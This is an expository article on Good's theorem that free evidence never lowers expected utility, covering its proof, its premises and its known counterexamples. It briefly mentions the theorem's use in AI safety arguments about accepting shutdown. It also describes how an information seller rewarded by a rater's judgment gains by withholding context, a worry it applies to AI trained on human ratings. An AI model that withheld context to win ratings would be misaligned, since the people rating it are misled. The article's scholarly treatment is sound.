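# Good's theorem on the value of free evidence and its exceptions

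## What Good proved and how the proof works

Good's theorem, which the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, is a result in decision theory about the value of evidence. Suppose someone has to choose between several acts and can first find something out at no cost. Good proved that if this person maximizes expected utility, as the standard theory of rational choice requires, looking first and choosing afterwards has at least as much expected utility as choosing straight away, and often more. The proof depends on premises about the agent and the world, and if one of them fails, a rational agent may turn down free evidence. AI safety researchers have borrowed the form of the theorem to argue that a machine unsure of what people want would let them switch it off.

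Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. Ayer was criticizing the logical conception of probability, on which a probability is a relation between a claim and some evidence, fixed by what the two mean. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells Ayer's example of a racehorse named Eclipse. "Eclipse will win" has one probability relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride, and another relative to that fact and much more about the race. On the logical conception, both numbers are correct, each for its own evidence. Any bettor would rather use the second, and Ayer argued that the logical conception cannot explain why. Rudolf Carnap's "principle of total evidence", that people should use all the evidence they have, only restates this preference as a rule.

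In a three-page philosophy paper, Good argued that people use probabilities to decide what to do, and that deciding on more evidence has higher expected utility than deciding on less. One could object that this justifies only gathering new evidence, while Carnap's principle concerns evidence already in hand. Good replied that evidence in hand is a kind of record and that consulting a record is itself an observation, which the theorem covers as long as the cost of consulting it is negligible. Torsell quotes Good as saying that "seventeen distinguished philosophers of science" (Ayer and his discussants) had missed the connection with rational choice.

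Others had proved the result before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a version in the 1920s in a two-page note he never published; the philosopher Brian Skyrms reproduces its diagram in *The Value of Knowledge*. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931. Leonard Savage proved the result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good acknowledged the influence of Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 textbook on statistical decisions.

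### The proof, line by line

Good worked within Savage's decision theory. A state is a way the world might be that lies outside the agent's control. An act is something the agent can choose, and an act and a state together determine an outcome. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the agent's probability for that state. These probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, so Good had, without saying so, abandoned the conception of probability that Ayer was attacking.

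Suppose an agent can choose between a safe act and a risky one. The safe act has a utility of 1 in every state. The risky act has a utility of 3 in a favourable state and −2 in an unfavourable one, and the agent thinks the two states equally likely. The risky act then has an expected utility of 0.5, so an agent who must choose now takes the safe act, and choosing now has an expected utility of 1.

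In general, let the states be $H_1, H_2, \ldots$ and the acts $A_1, A_2, \ldots$, and write $u_{ij}$ for the utility of act $A_j$ in state $H_i$. Choosing now is worth

$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

Suppose the agent can run a free test first. Its possible findings $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true. On learning $E_k$ the agent conditionalizes: it replaces each probability $P(H_i)$ with its earlier probability for $H_i$ conditional on $E_k$. Then it takes whichever act is best by the new probabilities. Before the test it cannot tell which finding will come, so it weights the value of each later choice by the probability of the finding that leads to it:

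$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij}.$$

The factor $P(E_k)$ is the same for every act, so it can move inside the maximum. There it multiplies $P(H_i \mid E_k)$, and the product is the probability that $H_i$ and $E_k$ are both true, which also equals $P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)$. Looking first is therefore worth

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

The value of choosing now can take the same form. Since exactly one finding is true, the probabilities $P(E_k \mid H_i)$ add up to 1 in every state, and slipping in a factor of 1 changes nothing:

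$$\max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

Now the two expressions differ only in whether the agent maximizes before or after adding up over the findings. Write $f(j,k)$ for the inner sum, and pick the act that does best overall. For any single finding, the act that is best for that finding scores at least as high as this overall winner. Adding up over the findings gives the theorem:

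$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

In words, the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the average.

In a numerical example, the agent has a test that is right 80% of the time in either state. Each cell below shows $f(j,k)$, the part of an act's total expected utility that comes from one finding.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
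| Risky act | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best in each column | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

An agent who looks before choosing can take the best cell in each column instead of committing to a whole row, and the best cells can never add up to less than the best row. The value of information is the expected utility of learning and then choosing minus that of choosing now, which here is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A perfect test would raise the first figure from 1.5 to 2, since the agent would get 3 half the time and 1 the other half.

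A test that is right only 60% of the time adds no expected utility. After a positive result, the risky act has an expected utility of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, the same as the safe act, and after a negative result the safe act is better. Torsell states that the inequality is strict unless the set of best acts is the same after every finding. On that wording, the 60% test should have some value, because the risky act is among the best acts after a positive result but not after a negative one. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) gives a condition that handles this case correctly: looking is strictly better if the agent gives positive probability to a finding after which the act it would have chosen without looking is no longer among the best.

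Looking can also be understood as adding options to the agent's menu. A plan is a rule, fixed in advance, for which act to take after each finding. The test makes new plans available, such as "risky if positive, safe if negative". The agent can still plan to take the safe act whatever the result, so she loses no options by looking. Pettigrew draws the corollary that evidence is worthless when the menu already contains options that pay the same as these plans. If the agent could buy, without looking, a contract that paid exactly what the plan pays, the test would add nothing to the menu.

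Savage's sure-thing principle leads to the same conclusion. It says that if someone would prefer one option to another whether they learned that a claim was true or that it was false, they should prefer it before finding out. An agent would be glad to have looked after a positive result and would not regret looking after a negative one, so by the principle it should want to look. Good's theorem tends to fail in theories of choice that give up the sure-thing principle.

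### What the agent expects and what it gets

Good's theorem is about the agent's expectation before looking, and the actual payoff can be lower. With the 80% test, there is a 0.4 chance that the state is favourable and the result positive, in which case looking raises the payoff from 1 to 3. There is a 0.1 chance that the state is unfavourable and the result positive, in which case looking lowers the payoff from 1 to −2 and the agent would have been better off not looking. In the remaining cases the agent plays safe, as it would have done without the test. The expected gain is 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.3, which leaves the 0.5 from the table.

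Evidence can lead to a worse outcome even when the test makes no error. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, for an average of 7. They then learn, correctly, that it is not raining. Going out now averages 10, so they go out. But it is windy, and they get 6, which is 2 less than they would have got by staying in.

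Good returned to the limit in a 1974 note, "A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous". Someone better informed than the agent can reasonably expect the evidence to harm the agent. For example, an onlooker who already knows that the state is unfavourable expects the agent to get 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 with the 80% test, compared with 1 without it.

The same gap is a problem for anyone who has to pay for information. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) distinguish the value a buyer puts on information before seeing it from the value she puts on it afterwards. In their example, an event has a probability of 0.1. A persuasive claim raises that to 0.4, and further context brings it back to 0.2. A seller whose reward depends on how far the buyer judges her own estimate to have moved earns more by leaving out the context. They worry about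 this for AI systems trained on human ratings, where the rater is in the buyer's position. Good's theorem still holds for this buyer, who does better in expectation with the context than without it, but the theorem gives the seller no reason to supply that context.

### Comparing one test with another

Good's inequality compares having evidence with having none. On Pettigrew's reading, Hosiasson's argument already covers the case in which one body of evidence contains all of another and more. The statistician David Blackwell settled the general question in work that began with a 1951 paper, "Comparison of Experiments". He proved that one experiment is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a noisier version of the first.

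A test is a "noisier version" of another if randomly altering the other's results can produce it. Misreporting the perfect test's result at random one time in five gives the 80% test, and misreporting the 80% test's result one time in three gives the 60% test. Half of Blackwell's theorem follows from this definition. An agent with the better test cannot be worse off, because it can always scramble the result at random and act as if it had the worse test. The other half is harder to prove. If one experiment is not a scrambled version of another, it is worth more than the other in some decision problem.

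If we misreport the result of any of these tests half the time, the output is pure noise, which is worth no more than no test. Good's theorem is the special case of Blackwell's theorem that compares an experiment with pure noise.

The words "in every decision problem" matter because a test's value depends on the payoffs. The 60% test is worthless in the running example, but it is worth 0.25 if the safe payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. Many pairs of evidence sources have no ranking that holds in every decision problem. For example, suppose a bell rings half the time in the favourable state and never in the unfavourable one, while a buzzer sounds half the time in the unfavourable state and never in the favourable one. For the agent in the running example, access to the bell brings expected utility to 1.5 and access to the buzzer only to 1.25. If the risky act's payoffs are swapped between the two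 states, these figures swap as well. Neither device is a noisier version of the other, so which is better depends on the decision.

### Ramsey's curve, and learning without conditionalization

Ramsey's note approaches the theorem through a graph of the expected utility of the best available act against the probability $p$ of the favourable state. In the example, the safe act is a flat line at height 1, and the risky act is a line rising from −2 at $p = 0$ to 3 at $p = 1$. The agent takes whichever is higher, so the curve is $V(p) = \max(1,\; 5p - 2)$, which is flat up to $p = 0.6$ and then rises. A curve like this is convex, which means that a straight line joining two points on it never passes below it.

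A test moves the agent's probability from 0.5 to one of two values. With the 80% test these are 0.2 and 0.8, where the curve has heights 1 and 2. At $p = 0.5$, the line between those points has height 1.5 and the curve has height 1. The gap of 0.5 is the value of information. The perfect test moves the probability to 0 or 1, and the line then has height 2 at $p = 0.5$, so the gap is 1. With the 60% test the two values, 0.4 and 0.6, both lie on the flat stretch of the curve, so there is no gap. Ramsey's own curve was smooth. He supposed that the agent can adjust its act continuously, so that any shift in $p$ calls for a slightly different act, and he argued that the curve then bends upward everywhere. Any evidence that moves $p$ therefore has some value.

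The picture does not involve conditionalization. It requires the later probabilities to average out to the present one and the agent to be right to trust them, but it does not specify how the agent arrives at them. This matters because much learning happens without becoming certain of a proposition. Someone who glances at a label in poor light may end up 90% sure that they have the right bottle, without being able to name a fact they learned. Richard Jeffrey's rule for such cases, probability kinematics, gives new probabilities to the members of some partition and leaves every probability conditional on those members unchanged.

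Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, showed that Good's result holds for an agent who learns in Jeffrey's way. In Skyrms's sketch of the argument, the agent may be unable to put into words what it will see, but it can describe where its probabilities might end up. Skyrms therefore treats the proposition "my probabilities over this partition will be such and such" as what the agent learns. If the agent regards the experience as a legitimate way of learning, its present beliefs have the same structure as if it were going to conditionalize on that proposition, so Good's proof applies with these propositions as the findings. A later paper, *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence*, gives a similar result for uncertain evidence in the form of likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another.

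Skyrms then dropped the partition too. The agent might be about to do nothing except think. All he kept was the condition now called reflection: one's present probability for a claim, given that one's later probability for it will be $x$, is $x$. (Strictly, he stated it for the agent's whole set of later probabilities at once.) It follows that present probabilities are the average of the possible later ones, and a standard fact about convex curves, Jensen's inequality, finishes the proof:

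$$E[V(p_{\text{later}})] \;\ge\; V(E[p_{\text{later}}]) \;=\; V(p_{\text{now}}).$$

The proof needs the agent to trust its later probabilities as well as expect them to average to its present ones. Pettigrew describes someone who is 50-50 about rain and who, by looking, will become sure of the opposite of the truth. Their later probabilities, 0 and 1, average to 0.5, just as they would with a perfect test. In that position, the agent from the example would play safe in the favourable state and take the risk in the unfavourable one, for an average of −0.5. Reflection rules this case out because it requires the agent's present probability for rain, given that it will later be certain of rain, to be 1, and here it is 0. An agent who is sure to conditionalize on the true member of a partition satisfies reflection automatically, so Good did not need to mention it.

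Huttegger (2014) reverses the argument in *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge*, deriving reflection from the postulate that a genuine learning experience cannot foreseeably lead to worse decisions than one could have made before it. Good's theorem then serves as a test of what counts as learning, which a blow to the head fails even though it changes one's probabilities. Pettigrew finds the test elegant but too strict. A glance at a clock without numerals surely teaches something, since it rules out most times of day, but one would do better to make some bets without looking.

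The theorem needs slightly less than reflection. Kevin Dorst and colleagues found the exact condition in 2021 and call it Total Trust. It requires that, supposing one's later self will expect some quantity to be at least $t$, one now expects it to be at least $t$ as well. The two conditions differ only when the later self may be unsure what its own probabilities are.

Graham Oddie proved a parallel result about accuracy in 1997. Learning which member of a partition is true never lowers the expected accuracy of one's probabilities, provided that the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, meaning that an agent always expects its present probabilities to be more accurate than any fixed alternative. Squared error is one such measure. At a probability of 0.5, the agent in the example expects a squared error of 0.25. The 80% test reduces that to 0.16 and the 60% test to 0.24, so the 60% test slightly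 improves expected accuracy even though it was useless for the decision. This is consistent with strict propriety because the probabilities the agent adopts after a test depend on the result, so they are not a fixed alternative.

### The premises

Good's own version of the proof takes the following for granted. Skyrms was careful to bring several of these assumptions into the open.

1. The evidence is free. Collecting it costs nothing and changes neither the available options nor the value of any outcome, which is why the same $u_{ij}$ appears on both sides of the inequality. If there is a cost, the agent subtracts it: the 80% test is worth having at any price below 0.5.

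2. The possible findings form a partition, and the agent learns the one that is true. Without this the probabilities $P(E_k \mid H_i)$ need not add up to 1, and the two expressions no longer match.

3. The agent is certain that it will conditionalize on what it finds and then maximize expected utility. Being disposed to do so is too little, since the calculation takes place beforehand and an agent who doubts its later self will weight the later choices differently. Some agents also update or weigh risk by other rules, and for them the inequality can reverse.

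4. Neither looking nor acting bears on the state. The proof uses one probability $P(H_i)$ for each state, whether or not the agent looks and whichever act it takes. Skyrms illustrates the failure with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, makes sure of it by lighting it. The premise also fails when somebody else predicts the agent's choice, or responds to the fact that it looked.

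## When the agent updates or weighs risk differently

For each of Good's assumptions about the agent, including the unstated one that her probabilities are precise, philosophers have found cases in which an agent who violates it refuses free evidence and still seems rational. They disagree about whether these cases count against the theorem or show that the agent is irrational after all.

### A clock without numerals

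The philosopher Timothy Williamson devised a case in which the possible findings seem not to form a partition. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow turned it into a counterexample to Good's theorem, using a clock with sixty positions. Ye gives a simpler version with four positions in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*.

An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point to any of four positions, numbered here 1 to 4 around the dial. The agent thinks the positions equally likely. A glance lets her rule out only the position opposite the true one. If the hand is at 1, she learns that it is at 4, 1 or 2, and if it is at 2, she learns that it is at 1, 2 or 3. These findings overlap, so they are not a partition. She may bet that the position is even, bet that it is odd, or decline both bets. If she bets, she wins 0.4 if she is right and loses 0.6 if she is wrong.

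Without looking, she values each bet at 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, so she declines and gets 0. Suppose instead that she looks and the hand is at 1. Two of the three positions she can't rule out are even, so the bet on even seems to be worth about 0.07 and she takes it. But 1 is odd, so she loses 0.6. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, because an odd position always has even neighbours and vice versa. She can work this out in advance, so she knows she will lose 0.6 if she looks.

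She can't correct for this after looking because she doesn't know exactly what her evidence is. If she knew that she had learned "4, 1 or 2", she could infer that the hand was at 1. But as far as she can tell, the hand may be at 2, in which case she would have learned something else. Some philosophers deny that someone can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Ahmed and Salow reply that it is far from obvious how inexact perception works, and that a supposed platitude like "look before you leap" shouldn't depend on the answer.

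Ahmed and Salow also give a variant that addresses the doubt that an agent can act on probabilities she can't identify. In it, she sees the hand for slightly longer when it is at an odd position, long enough to pin it down. She then favours odd wherever the hand is, because she is certain of odd if the position is odd and gives odd a probability of 2/3 if it is even. She knows what she will prefer after looking, and she still expects to lose 0.1.

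A third objection is that a real glance would leave most of the probability on the middle of the range, say 0.8 on the true position and 0.1 on each neighbour, so she would bet correctly on odd or even. But looking can still leave her worse off with other bets. Suppose a bet pays −1 at position 1, 5 at positions 2 and 4, and −40 at position 3. Without looking, she declines it. After looking, she declines it everywhere except at position 1, where she accepts it because it seems to be worth 0.2, and loses 1.

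Overlapping findings are sometimes harmless. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, who can take 1 for certain or gamble on 3 against −2 at even odds, hears a bell whenever the state is favourable but doesn't notice when it stays silent. Her two possible findings, "favourable" and "favourable or unfavourable", overlap. She gambles if she hears the bell and otherwise plays safe, for an average of 2, the same as with a perfect test. This case satisfies Total Trust, the condition that Kevin Dorst and colleagues identified, but the clock case does not. She can trust the bell because it makes her more confident only of something true. In the clock case, if she now supposes that she will become 2/3 sure of "even", she should be certain of "odd" under that supposition.

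According to Ahmed and Salow, the economist John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that the theorem also fails for people who mishandle ordinary partitional signals, for instance through forgetfulness or wishful thinking. In the clock example, the theorem is supposed to fail even though the person makes no such mistake. Ye lists Nilanjan Das among the philosophers who have responded to cases like this one by giving up the idea that free evidence is always valuable.

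### Doubting one's own updating

Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that she will conditionalize. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that few people have grounds for this certainty. Whether someone will conditionalize is an empirical question, and psychologists have documented many ways in which people don't. An agent who gave zero probability to failing to conditionalize would also have to keep it at zero after learning that she had taken a drug that impairs her reasoning.

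In Neth's first example, Ann knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning 1 or losing 2, or decline, and she may watch the first toss before deciding. If she conditionalizes, the first toss makes no difference and she declines. But she gives a small probability ε to committing the gambler's fallacy, becoming 90% confident that the second toss will differ from the first, and betting. By her present probabilities that bet is worth −0.5, so watching is worth −ε/2. Watching has this negative value because she gives the fallacy some probability, whether or not she would in fact commit it.

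In the first example the first toss was irrelevant, so Ann had nothing to gain by watching it. In a second example the coin has an unknown bias, and whichever side comes up first has a 2/3 probability of coming up again. Ann can make a small bet on either side, winning or losing 1, or a large one, winning 2 or losing 10. If she conditionalizes, she makes the small bet on the side she has seen and expects to gain 1/3. With probability ε she overreacts and makes the large bet, which is worth −2 by her present probabilities. (Neth sets her inflated confidence at 0.9, but the two bets are equally good at that value, so it must be slightly higher for her to prefer the large one.) Watching is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is above 1/7.

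Neth proves that any positive chance of failing to conditionalize makes it rational to refuse free evidence in some decision problem. Suppose Ann's probability for a claim, given some finding, is now 0.5, but she might move to 0.7 if she learned the finding. She is offered a bet that wins 2 if the claim is true, loses 3 if it is false, and is called off if the finding is false. The bet breaks even at a probability of 0.6. She would decline it now but might accept it after looking, so she is better off not looking.

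The proof assumes that payoffs can take whatever values the bet requires, and that Ann's lapses are unrelated to which act is best. The second assumption is needed because someone who saw the first toss and foresaw the second would do better than if she had conditionalized on what she saw. Under this assumption, doubt never raises the value of information.

The result is limited because the bet is tailored to the agent's particular lapse. In the biased-coin example, Ann should still watch if she thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of overreacting. But if she thinks there is any chance of overreacting, the theorem no longer holds for every decision problem.

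### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Other agents refuse evidence even though they fully trust themselves to conditionalize. Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may care more about how badly things could go than expected utility allows. Under her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, an agent starts with the utility of an act's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. If $r(p) = p$, the result is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, a half chance of an improvement gets a weight of a quarter.

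Ye applies the squared function to a choice between two lotteries.

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Their risk-weighted values are

$$\text{Lottery 1: } 0 + \left(\tfrac12\right)^2 \cdot 1 + \left(\tfrac16\right)^2 \cdot 1 \approx 0.28,$$

$$\text{Lottery 2: } -1 + \left(\tfrac56\right)^2 \cdot 1 + \left(\tfrac13\right)^2 \cdot 4 \approx 0.14.$$

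If the agent chooses now, she takes lottery 1. Suppose she can first find out whether state 3 holds. If it does, both lotteries pay 0. If it doesn't, states 1 and 2 have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and she switches to lottery 2 because she values it at about 1.22 and lottery 1 at about 1.11. So if she finds out, she gets lottery 2's payoffs in every state. She now values those payoffs at 0.14, which is less than she values lottery 1, so she would rather not know. An expected utility maximizer would take lottery 2 with or without the information.

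Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that this problem is general. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, a preference between two options should not depend on what happens in the cases where both lead to the same outcome. Suppose someone violates it by preferring $b$ to $a$ but also preferring "$a$ if $E$, otherwise $c$" to "$b$ if $E$, otherwise $c$". If she finds out whether $E$ is true before choosing, and learning $E$ doesn't change her preference for $b$ over $a$, she will pick $b$ when $E$ is true and get $c$ otherwise. That is the package she likes less, so she prefers not to find out.

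Many people have preferences of this kind. In a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, here with smaller sums, they prefer a sure $1,000 to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1,000, a 10% chance of $2,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. Campbell-Moore and Salow explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019) that anyone with both preferences will want to avoid a piece of free information in one of the two choices.

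Buchak argues in defence that evidence can mislead someone into choosing a worse act than she would have chosen without it. In Ye's example, finding out that state 3 is false makes the agent worse off by 3 if state 1 holds and better off by 3 if state 2 holds. The gain is twice as likely as the loss, so an expected utility maximizer would accept the evidence, but an agent who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may reasonably think the risk too great.

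Critics take the refusal of free evidence as a reason to reject the risk-weighted rule. Ray Briggs objected in 2015 that risk-weighted agents are inconsistent over time as well as averse to information, and Buchak has called the aversion a serious drawback. Neth answers that expected utility maximizers sometimes refuse free evidence too, so the objection loses much of its force. I think it keeps some force because Ann, who maximizes expected utility, refuses only because she might reason badly later, whereas the risk-weighted agent refuses while certain of making no mistake.

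Buchak suggested that such an agent might still have an epistemic duty to gather the evidence, even where doing so is bad for her practical goals. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue against this by asking how accurate she should expect her probabilities to be. Suppose she gives a claim a probability of 0.65, and a test will move it to 0.7 or 0.6 with equal chances. They score accuracy with a measure fitted to the squared risk function, so that she always regards her present probability as the best single guess. On that measure, the risk-weighted value of taking the test is −0.470, which is worse than the −0.455 for staying at 0.65. They prove that every smooth risk function that gives improvements less than their ordinary weight leads to cases like this. If epistemic duties depend on an agent's attitude to risk, then Graham Oddie's result about accuracy fails for these agents, as Good's does.

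### When learning makes probabilities less precise

Some philosophers hold that a rational person needn't have a precise probability for everything. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler would pay at most 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 euros if Germany wins the next World Cup, and would sell it for no less than 90. A set of probability functions that assign a German win values from 0.1 to 0.9 represents this attitude better than any single number.

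Let $X$ be the claim that Germany wins and $H$ the claim that a fair coin, which has nothing to do with football, lands heads. Someone who knows both results offers to say whether "$H$ if and only if $X$" is true. Take any function in the set and call its probability for $X$ $x$. The claim is true if both happen or neither does, so its probability is $x/2 + (1-x)/2 = 1/2$, whatever $x$ is. If it turns out to be true, then

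$$P(H \mid H \leftrightarrow X) = \frac{x/2}{1/2} = x.$$

If it turns out to be false, the probability of heads becomes $1 - x$. Either way, the probability of heads spreads from exactly 1/2 to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, which statisticians call dilation. If nothing were known about $X$, the range would cover almost the whole interval from 0 to 1.

Suppose the agent can bet on heads, winning 1 or losing 0.9. Before the announcement, the bet has an expected value of 0.05 on every probability function in her set. Afterwards, its expected value ranges from −0.71 to 0.81 across the set. If she ranks acts by their worst expected value, she will decline the bet whatever she hears and get 0. Beforehand, she therefore values hearing the announcement at 0 and not hearing it at 0.05, so she would pay any amount below 0.05 to avoid hearing it. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, likewise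 argue that people with sets of probabilities can do better by ignoring information, even when it bears on what they are trying to predict.

Good's theorem holds for each function in the set but fails for the set as a whole. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, explain this by comparing the agent to a committee whose members have one function each. The member who gives Germany a probability of 0.9 would like to hear the answer and then bet only if the claim is true, a plan she values at 0.405. But she knows that the committee will follow its most pessimistic member and decline the bet, so she too would rather the committee didn't ask.

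Bradley and Steele offer a partial repair by replacing the worst-case rule with one that rules out an act only if every function in the set ranks some other act above it. Under this rule, both betting and declining are permissible after the announcement. Before the announcement, hearing the answer might lead to either act, so it has a range of values under each function. By Good's theorem, the top of that range is at least as high as the value of not hearing the answer. They prove that looking at the evidence is always permissible under this rule. Not looking may also be permissible, even if the agent must pay to avoid the evidence, but it is never required.

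They think that nobody with imprecise probabilities can do better. An agent could insist on a complete ranking of her options, but she would then have to give up independence, and Wakker's argument would apply to her. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld wrote in 2008 that expected utility theory was the only theory they knew of that never requires or permits paying to avoid free data, provided it uses a single probability function whose values add up in the usual way even over infinitely many possibilities. They count this in the theory's favour, if one may demand this of a theory at all.

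### Evidence that pleases or hurts

Someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* or take a walk has good reason not to learn who the murderer is before choosing. Bradley and Steele say that this evidence isn't free in Good's sense, since knowing the solution makes reading the book a different and duller experience. The evidence costs no money, but it lowers the value of one of the outcomes.

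Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* also identifies a subtler failure in this case. Conditional on the butler having done it, the reader still expects to enjoy the book, because her enjoyment depends on not knowing the culprit and hardly at all on who the culprit is. Once someone tells her that the butler did it, she no longer expects to enjoy the book, because she has also learned that she knows the culprit. The findings therefore have to include facts about what she knows. But then they leave out the possibility that the butler did it and she never finds out, so they don't form a partition.

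Some people also refuse medical tests, and Neth lists fear of bad news and mistrust of doctors among the usual explanations. If they dread the news itself, the test is not free in the theorem's sense, so their refusal is no counterexample. Neth suggests that some refuse for another reason, that they or their doctors might read too much into a small change in a blood marker and order needless treatment. The same worry could explain why teachers grade papers without names on them and why investors avoid checking their portfolios every day.

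Refusal alone doesn't show which motive a patient has, and Neth claims only that self-doubt is a plausible one. But the two motives sometimes lead to different choices. A patient who only dreads the news should be happy for a doctor to see the result and act on it without telling her, but a patient who fears overreaction may not want the doctor to see it either. Neither refusal refutes Good's theorem, because each patient fails to meet one of its premises.

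### Following the plan that looked best

Ye thinks that evidence is more valuable than these cases suggest, because looking only adds to the plans available to an agent. If she is certain to follow whichever available plan looks best beforehand, more informative evidence can't make her worse off by her own present standards. This holds for overlapping findings, for risk weighting, and for most proposed rules for imprecise probabilities. It even helps someone like Ann, who can arrange to carry out her plan automatically instead of trusting herself to update.

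In the clock case, the agent could plan to decline both bets whatever she sees, but she could do better by planning to do the opposite of what her updated probabilities recommend. If she correctly registers what she has learned 80% of the time, as Ye supposes, betting as those probabilities recommend is worth −0.4 and doing the opposite is worth 0.2. In the other two cases, the best plan is to ignore the evidence, so looking neither helps nor harms the agent. The risk-weighted agent should take lottery 1 whatever she finds out, and the agent with dilated probabilities should bet on heads whatever she hears.

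The main objection is that following the plan can mean acting against one's preferences at the time. Once the risk-weighted agent learns that state 3 is false, she prefers lottery 2, but the plan requires her to take lottery 1. Many decision theorists, including Seidenfeld and Patrick Maher, think that a rational agent should instead predict her later preferences and take them into account when choosing now. On their view, she should refuse to look. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defend sticking to the plan, and Buchak has suggested that the dispute depends on whether an agent is one person extended over time or a series of selves with separate interests.

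Ye takes no side and claims only that evidence is valuable for agents who stick to their plans. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this kind of defence of gathering evidence somewhat trivial. An agent who conditionalizes on a partition and maximizes expected utility doesn't need the resolve to stick to her plan, because she will still want to follow the plan that looked best beforehand after she has seen the evidence.

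## When looking changes what others predict or do

An agent who has precise probabilities, always conditionalizes and maximizes expected utility can still have reason to refuse free evidence. Good's proof also assumes that neither looking nor acting bears on the state. This is reasonable if the state is tomorrow's weather, but less reasonable if it is what somebody has predicted about her or what somebody will do on hearing that she looked.

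The dependence can be causal, as when Costello lights his match to test it, or merely evidential, when an act is a sign of a past event it cannot change. Decision theorists disagree about whether merely evidential dependence should count in a choice, and the answer affects how far Good's theorem holds.

### A peek into the opaque box

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted she would take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

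Evidential decision theory ranks an act by the utility one should expect given that one performs it. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory ranks an act by the utility it can be expected to cause. The $1,000,000 is either already in place or not, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either case, so this theory recommends taking both.

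Skyrms adds the offer of a peek into the opaque box before the choice, and stipulates that the predictor is just as accurate about people who get the offer. Once the agent has seen the contents, both theories tell her to take both boxes. An evidential decision theorist can foresee this. Given that she looks, the box is 99% likely to be empty, so looking is worth

$$0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

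If she chooses without looking, she expects 990,000, so the value of the information is −979,000 and she refuses to look. Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz had already shown in 1980 that Good's theorem fails in evidential decision theory. Under that theory, with these sums, she takes one box and refuses to look whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Schwarz shows that relabelling the states as "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" doesn't save the theorem, even though the probabilities of these states don't depend on what the agent does. Good's formula weights each finding by its present probability. Suppose the agent is convinced that she will refuse the peek and take one box, so she is 99% sure the opaque box is full. The formula then gives looking a value of 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000, but she is this sure that the box is full only because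 she expects not to look.

The result also bears on a defence of evidential decision theory. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells explored the idea that an agent who notices which way she is leaning gains information that makes her act no longer evidence about the prediction. The theory would then recommend taking both boxes. Skyrms replies that whether she should take in this information and recalculate is a question about the value of evidence, and evidential decision theory may recommend against it.

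### Causal decision theory and the rain

A causal decision theorist has no reason to refuse the peek. She will take both boxes anyway and looking can't change what they contain, so for her the peek is worth exactly nothing. Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory in general. In his version, a state $K_i$ specifies everything outside the agent's control that settles how likely each act is to lead to each consequence $C_j$, and the expected utility of an act $A$ is

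$$U(A) = \sum_i P(K_i) \sum_j P(C_j \mid A, K_i)\, u(C_j, A, K_i).$$

The inner sum takes the place of $u_{ij}$ in Good's proof, so the proof still works if that sum is the same after every finding. Skyrms gives two conditions that together guarantee this. Given the act and the state, the findings must not change how much the agent values a consequence, and they must not change the chance of that consequence. The first condition is one way of saying that the evidence is free. The second means that the findings only indicate which state obtains, and Skyrms thinks it is already met if the states are properly specified.

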